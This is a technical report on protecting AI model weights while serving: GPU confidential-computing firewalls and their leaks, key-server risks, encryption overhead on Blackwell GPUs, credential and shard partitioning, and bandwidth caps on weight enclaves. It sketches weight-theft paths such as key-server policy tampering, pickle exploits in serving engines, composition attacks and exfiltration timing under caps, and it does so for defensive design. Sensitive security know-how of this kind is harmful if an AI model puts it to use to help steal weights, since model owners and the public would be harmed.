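Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the H100's whole 16 MB range of control registers from the host. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero. However, 1,042 fields still returned values, and NVIDIA doesn't document what most of its registers do.

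Gu and colleagues also found leaks in the traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU. The driver encrypts the content of its commands but leaves much of the surrounding metadata readable, and the timing of some transfers hints at their size. These leaks expose metadata rather than weights, but the researchers could not assess the data path through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs, because its code is closed.

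A key server adds a potential holder of the plaintext weights, whoever controls its policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over the model owner's cloud administrator account, edits the key server's policy and decrypts the stored weights without accessing a serving host. An owner can avoid this by generating and keeping the key inside a TEE, which is harder to build. The owner can also keep the key server offline except when a host needs to load weights, but that conflicts with software that starts new workers whenever traffic rises.

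### What still holds the weights

The confidential virtual machine is also a holder, because it has the weights in plaintext between decrypting them and encrypting them for the GPU. A design in which only the GPU can obtain the key would avoid this, but NVIDIA's design depends on the virtual machine, so an operator who uses it has to protect two TEEs, the virtual machine and the GPU. If the virtual machine reads the checkpoint through its page cache or backs up the weights to main memory, it keeps them after loading finishes.

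A TEE does not protect the weights from flaws in the software inside it. An attacker who exploits a pickle flaw in vLLM or SGLang runs commands inside the virtual machine, with the same access as the serving engine. Gu and colleagues conclude that anyone who compromises the virtual machine has effectively defeated the GPU's protection too.

The GPU also remains a holder, because its processor needs the weights in plaintext. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe the weights as encrypted in GPU memory. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, state instead that the firewall protects this memory without encrypting each byte. Their account agrees with Gu and colleagues' and fits their own measurement that a B300, from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, multiplies matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed in confidential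 mode.

The design therefore does not cover an attacker who can physically probe the memory inside the GPU's package. Gu and colleagues note that such an attack is difficult and would probably destroy the chip.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) also calls for protection against physical attacks. This preliminary draft turns RAND's fifth security level into specific requirements, with advice from security staff at AI companies, former government officials and others. It requires tamper protection wherever a chip holds plaintext and suggests that a chip could erase its data when it detects tampering. It also requires that the accelerator, on its own, block the host's access to the accelerator's memory. The draft notes that Blackwell's isolation depends on the processor's TEE and that commercial vendors exclude physical attacks from their threat models.

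The draft also describes a composition attack, in which a compromised host could combine individually harmless operations into a sequence that copies weights out of the GPU. Today's accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this. In one research design, the firmware checks that operations run in an approved order, but the draft leaves open whether such checks are feasible for ordinary workloads.

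### Why several GPUs are harder to protect

When a model runs on one GPU, a TEE has to protect a single connection between the processor and the GPU. When it runs on several, the GPUs also exchange activations for every token, and some of that traffic can reveal a user's prompt or part of the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left the links between accelerators out of scope in June 2025. The SL5 draft requires accelerators to encrypt all data on these links and to verify one another's identity without relying on the host.

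On the H100 generation, NVIDIA gave a whole group of connected GPUs to one customer and treated the links between them as private. Blackwell can encrypt traffic over NVLink, so several customers can share a host. On a host with eight B300s, Yin and Wang ran two confidential virtual machines with two GPUs each, and each machine saw only its own GPUs. Data moved between the two GPUs in a pair at 510 GB per second.

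The host's operator still controls the switches that connect the GPUs. Fabric Manager, software that runs outside the confidential virtual machines, sets which GPUs can reach one another. Yin and Wang found that a customer can check the health of its links but can't verify Fabric Manager or the routing tables it creates. Encryption limits what a misdirected message would reveal, but the customer still has to trust the operator for part of the setup.

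### What encryption costs on eight Blackwell GPUs

Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, measured the slowdown on one host with two Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200 GPUs. They ran each test once with confidential mode and once without. Their inference tests covered seven models, from Qwen3.5-0.8B to the 397-billion-weight Qwen3.5-397B. They measured only speed, not whether the protection works.

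They attribute the slowdown to four boundaries, although at the last one the GPU loses a function and nothing is encrypted:

- Copies between the processor and a GPU run at about 10 GB per second, because one processor core does the encryption for each GPU.
- Each piece of work that the processor gives the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer to submit.
- Large copies between GPUs over NVLink are 11% to 18% slower, and small writes take about four times as long.
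- The NVLink switches can no longer send one message to several GPUs at once, so some software needs a slower method.

Group operations also slow down. The measured speed fell from 185 to 156 GB per second (16%) for an all-reduce and from 149 to 130 (13%) for an all-to-all, in which every GPU sends data to every other, though Asad and Grunseid give both drops as about 10%.

The effect on users depends on how the software splits the model. The table shows the loss of throughput for answers of 256 tokens, with 32 requests at a time:

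| Prompt length (tokens) | MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs, attention split by tensor parallelism (TP) | Qwen3.5-397B on eight GPUs, attention copied to each GPU and experts spread out |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 9.0% | 11.1% |
| 8,000 | 12.6% | 8.3% |
| 16,000 | 11.4% | 2.2% |
| 32,000 | 14.5% | 1.9% |

With tensor parallelism (TP), a longer prompt means more encrypted traffic for the attention layers. Without it, the GPUs exchange no attention results, and the fixed overhead becomes a smaller share of the total work as the prompt grows. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the layout because the models and the number of GPUs also differ.

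For long prompts, Asad and Grunseid recommend data-parallel attention with expert parallelism, even though it gives each host in a larger unit a bigger share of the model.

With realistic settings, the overall slowdown was small:

| Test | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| One GPU, Qwen3-8B, standard SGLang | 34% to 39% |
| One GPU, Qwen2.5-72B, modified SGLang | Usually about 1% or less, 6.5% at worst |
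| Four GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7, TP | 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7, TP | 2.8% to 3.6% |
| Eight GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7, TP, answers of only 256 tokens | 14% |

The large loss in the first row comes from the serving software. SGLang normally copies each new token to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode, the program has to wait for this copy, which leaves the GPU idle. Asad and Grunseid moved the copy to a separate thread, which removed most of the loss.

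Yin and Wang found the same problem in vLLM. On a B300, confidential mode reduced throughput by 13% to 27% when the GPU was busy generating text, and by about 1% in a test with light traffic. Turning off one scheduling option recovered 57% of the loss for one model. Most of their figures come from single runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Loading also slows down. Yin and Wang took 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B with vLLM's default method and 8.4 seconds with a loader that uses several encrypted channels at once. An operator who adds workers during busy periods would need something like the faster loader.

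MiniMax-M2.7 reached 94% of its eight-GPU throughput on four GPUs, so Asad and Grunseid recommend splitting a model across no more GPUs than necessary. An operator with eight GPUs would then run two complete copies instead of one. In this case a thief needs access to only one host either way, but for larger models, using fewer GPUs per copy works against the protection gained by splitting the weights across hosts.

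### Encrypting the links between hosts

GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network adapter read and write GPU memory directly, does not work on Blackwell in confidential mode, according to Asad and Grunseid. Data for another host has to go through both hosts' main memory, which is slower. This slows both the transfer of the KV cache from prefill to decode and the traffic inside a unit that spans several hosts.

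Neither team measured this, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. At 10 GB per second for each GPU, a host with eight GPUs could send at most about 80 GB per second. DeepSeek's traffic figures from early 2025 give these requirements for each host:

| Traffic leaving a host | Amount per second | Fits within 80 GB per second? |
|---|---|---|
| KV cache from a prefill host | About 5 GB | Yes |
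| Hidden states between two pipeline stages, at a decode host's token rate | About 0.2 GB | Yes |
| Tokens sent to and from experts on other hosts | Up to about 148 GB | No |

The pipeline figure is hypothetical, since DeepSeek used expert parallelism for decode. The estimate also leaves out delays and the processor time for encryption. Even so, separate prefill and decode pools look possible in confidential mode, while spreading experts over many hosts looks impractical without direct RDMA. Operators who want a unit to span several hosts could use pipeline parallelism between hosts and tensor parallelism within each one, as in LMSYS's PP2-TP8 layout. Asad and Grunseid expect pipeline traffic to add almost no overhead in confidential mode.

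The proposed fix is a standard called TDISP, which would let a GPU and a network adapter join the confidential virtual machine as trusted devices and then exchange data directly. Asad and Grunseid report that their system did not yet have the necessary hardware and driver support.

#### Vera Rubin

NVIDIA's newest generation, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends protection to a full rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA lists the platform as in full production. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection between the CPUs and GPUs, including all NVLink traffic. A serving unit could therefore span several hosts in a rack without using RDMA, and prefill and decode pools in the same rack could exchange caches over NVLink.

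Protection between racks is less clear. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* describes NVIDIA networking software that encrypts traffic at up to 800 gigabits per second (100 GB/s). This protects data on the network, but it doesn't mean a network adapter can read a GPU's protected memory directly. The abstract of a June talk by two NVIDIA engineers (Nertney and Gilson, 2026) mentions a "multi-node solution" for confidential computing but doesn't specify which links it covers. An operator should therefore not assume that KV transfers between racks can use RDMA inside the protected boundary.

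Attesting a whole rack is also harder than attesting one GPU. Nertney and Gilson list the difficulty of attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one trusted system. Without a secure way to tie the parts together, an attacker could substitute a component or pass off another machine's genuine report as coming from this one. In a survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium and the research firm IDC, cited by VentureBeat, 84% of respondents had trouble validating attestation and 75% lacked people with the right skills.

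### Layout as a control

Without special hardware, an operator can also make each break-in less useful to an attacker by choosing where the shards go and who can access them.

#### Separate credentials and networks

Giving the prefill and decode pools different administrator credentials limits how many hosts one stolen credential can open. But each pool holds the whole model, as with pools from two hardware vendors, so a thief needs only one of the credentials. Dividing credentials by shard is better. If every unit in the fleet spans four hosts and splits the model the same way, one credential could cover all the hosts that hold the first quarter, another all those that hold the second, and so on, so that one stolen credential would expose only a quarter of the model.

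Suppose, purely for illustration, that a thief has an independent 5% chance of stealing any given credential:

| Credentials | What one stolen credential opens | Chance of a complete copy |
|---|---|---|
| One for the fleet | Every host | 5% |
| One for each pool | A pool with complete copies | 9.75% |
| One for each quarter of the model | Hosts that all hold the same quarter | 0.0006% |

The last figure is far too optimistic, because the same people or login system may manage all four credentials, and a flaw in shared software would bypass them. Separate credentials for each pool do little to protect the weights, but they help contain sabotage and protect the other pool's users.

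Prefill and decode pools can't be on completely separate networks, because a prefill host has to send the cache to a decode host. The operator can still block the ports for control messages and weight loading between the pools, which makes it harder for an intruder to move from one pool to the other. Hosts within a serving unit have to accept more of one another's traffic.

#### Giving each host only its own shard

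The four credentials help only if a host can't read the rest of the model from a shared disk. The operator can split the checkpoint in advance, encrypt each shard with its own key, and have the key server release each key only to hosts assigned to that shard. With a TEE, the key server can also check the host's software before releasing the key.

Giving each host only its own shard makes serving less flexible. The operator has to split the checkpoint again for every new layout, and a replacement host has to take over the failed host's shard. Load balancing that can move any expert to any host would no longer work. DeepSeek's rebalancing within each host comes closer to working, though a host would still need a source for the extra copies of busy experts.

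#### Keeping weight memory closed to remote reads

RDMA software can register the KV cache without registering the weights. This rules out features like R-Fork, but weight updates during reinforcement learning can continue because they need only write access. An operator who gives up R-Fork can recover some of the lost speed by loading weights faster from encrypted storage.

#### Larger units

Larger units mean fewer complete copies but more connections between hosts. The table shows a fleet of 128 hosts in which every unit has the same size and splits the model into non-overlapping parts:

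| Hosts per unit | Complete copies | Smallest complete set (hosts) | Links if all hosts in a unit exchange data | Links if each host only sends to the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 2 | 64 | 64 |
| 4 | 32 | 4 | 192 | 96 |
| 8 | 16 | 8 | 448 | 112 |
| 16 | 8 | 16 | 960 | 120 |

Expert parallelism needs the links in the fourth column, and pipeline parallelism needs those in the last, not counting any links used for control messages. Pipeline parallelism is again better, because an intruder has fewer direct routes to the other hosts.

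The extra links between hosts add risk only if an intruder can use them to take over the next host. By the earlier estimate, even a 10% chance of that adds far more risk than independent break-ins do, so it makes sense to secure the control messages between hosts first, for instance by giving each worker its own identity. After that, splitting each copy across two or four hosts instead of one is useful, but going to 16 mainly adds links, because break-ins with a shared cause soon account for most of the remaining risk.

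### Limiting what can leave

Capping outbound traffic slows theft of the weights but does not reduce the number of holders. In the SL5 draft, every system that needs direct access to the weights sits in a Weight Enclave, an isolated network within one building. Hardware limits how much data can leave the enclave per second, even if an intruder controls everything inside. Only signed and tested software can run in the enclave, and anything too large for the limit has to leave on encrypted physical media.

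The bandwidth cap has to go around the prefill and decode pools together. A cap on the link between them would be useless, because it would have to be high enough to let the KV cache traffic through. Assuming four bytes of text per token, the answers leaving the service in DeepSeek's one-day figures from 2025 come to about 7.8 MB per second, roughly one 60,000th of the cache traffic.

Over a whole day, though, those answers add up to about 672 GB, almost exactly the size of DeepSeek-V3 at one byte per weight. A cap that lets a large public service send its normal output would therefore also let a thief with full use of the connection take the whole model in a day. The operator can slow the theft by dividing the service into several enclaves, each with its own cap. One enclave with a single decode unit of 18 hosts, plus the prefill machines that supply it, would send about 1.1 MB per second,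 so taking the model would require just over a week. A thief who used only a tenth of the capacity, to avoid disrupting the service, would need more than two months. Compressing the weights to four bits would halve these times.

The SL5 draft states that a cap on outgoing data works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and that operators otherwise need different controls. It suggests keeping a model's reasoning inside the enclave and sending out only the final answer, or summarising results before they leave. The draft mainly covers models that a company uses internally for research, on a network with no outside connection, where output volume is easier to control than in a public service. It does not settle how large the cap should be.

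The limits also affect training. Under the draft, enclaves in different buildings can't connect over a network, so a company training one model across several sites might have to carry updates between them on physical media. The draft acknowledges that this could make such training infeasible.

### RAND's partitioned data centre

RAND's August 2026 design for secure inference data centres relies more heavily on partitions inside the facility. It divides the system into zones connected by data diodes (hardware that lets data travel in only one direction) and uses mathematical proofs to check the protocols that carry data between zones. RAND also proposes purpose-built components with as few features as possible, so that engineers have less to verify.

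A one-way link can deliver prompts without giving an intruder on the sending side a way to pull weights back through it. The answers have to leave over another link, and making that link one-way does not limit how much data flows out, so it still needs a cap.

One-way links also don't work with today's connection between prefill and decode, because the machines in the two pools send messages in both directions. An operator would have to redesign this exchange or keep both pools in the same zone, where each pool still has a complete copy of the weights.

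RAND recommends starting detailed designs and prototypes. Keeping the software fixed would be a significant burden for an AI company, because serving engines change quickly and many of the speed gains from splitting models come from those changes.
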